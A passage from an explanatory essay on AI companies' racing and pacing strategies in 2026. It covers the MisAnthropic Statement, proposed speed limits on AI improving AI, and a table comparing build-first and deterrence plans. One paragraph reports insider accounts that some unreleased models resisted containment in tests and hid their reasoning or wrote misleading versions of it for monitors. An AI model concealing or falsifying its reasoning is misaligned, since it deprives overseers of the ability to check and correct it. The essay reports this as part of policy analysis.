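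The threat also does nothing to align an AI. At best it gains time, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They think that if people let AIs improve AIs at full speed with existing safeguards, losing control is highly likely. They note that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that a state afraid of losing an AI race might accept a risk above 10%.

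### Racing and pacing in late 2026

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories object that Anthropic is rushing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control and give too much power to a few people. They call it "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

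One signatory was Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who had once helped write the research agenda for MIRI's build-first plan. Hendrycks said the signatories were united by fear of a company that has persuaded itself that everyone benefits if it dominates. Dai had said something similar about SIAI. But the coalition does not agree on an alternative. It includes people who want to halt AI and people who want to build it as fast as possible, so its size is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for any other plan.

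Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, lists the Center's more specific charges, which are that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, lobbied to weaken safety bills, and in February 2026 dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The last charge is the most relevant here. In 2023 Anthropic had said it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Within about three months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had moved away from promises that could have required them to fall behind while others continued.

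A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic was trying to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that companies compete on safety. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to do what its mission required. These answers address Anthropic's intentions and some of its conduct, but they do not fully answer the charge that it is racing, because a company that has to stay near the frontier must roughly keep pace with whoever is fastest, whatever its reasons.

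Anthropic's preferred solution is for everyone to slow down together. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company asked AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AIs may improve AIs, and government power over the pace of the most advanced work. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

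*AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a 14-day version of the speed limit is already running inside Anthropic. A company acting alone could probably manage that wait more easily than a 90-day one. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, those of a rival that keeps working grow by about 9% in two weeks and by nearly 80% in 90 days. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost all of it in a single 90-day wait. A law that applied to every American company would remove most of that disadvantage, though it would not bind China.

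Amodei still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are very large, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also wants the United States to work with China on safety while continuing to limit its access to chips. Such cooperation is hard to combine with a contest, because China has less reason to accept a slower pace if the rules keep it behind. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

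Some of the companies' own employees doubt that a slower pace would be enough. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, draws on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, many employees no longer believed that anyone could safely release the strongest of these models, which were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

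OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. A spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

That last point matters because employees were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would also bring back much of the build-first strategy without anyone choosing it. A company would have a private AI far stronger than anything its customers could buy, and could use it to build the next one. Outsiders would have no good way to check whether the company had solved alignment, which MIRI had at least intended to do before reaching that position.

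### What each plan kept

The belief that nobody can stop AI has survived best. Altman started from it in 2015, and Amodei still held a version of it in 2026. The demand that someone solve alignment before building has almost disappeared, largely because companies found they could build very capable systems without a theory of how those systems work. The idea of a decisive lead has moved from MIRI to people who advise governments, while the AI companies' public plans require only that they be among the leaders.

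| Plan | Lead it requires | Alignment solved before building? | Why trust the builder? | Can people stop AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, until about 2017 | Enough to keep others from building dangerous AI | Yes | Its leaders understand alignment and want to benefit everyone | No |
| OpenAI, 2015–2018 | First, or at the cutting edge | No, but with more secrecy near the end | A nonprofit with a board, and later a promise to assist a safer rival | No |
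| Anthropic, 2023–2026 | Near the front, to study the strongest models and influence others | No, researchers learn from real systems | Its safety practices and outside evaluators | No, but they can slow it |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024–2025 | None stated, though it aims straight for superintelligence | No, safety and capabilities advance together | It has no products to rush | Not part of the plan |
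| US national project | A decisive military advantage | No, the state must find a solution during the race | It answers to a democratic government | No |
| Deterrence by sabotage | None, since rivals attack anyone who seeks a decisive lead | No, the standoff only gains time | Rivals do not have to trust it | For a time, under threat of force |
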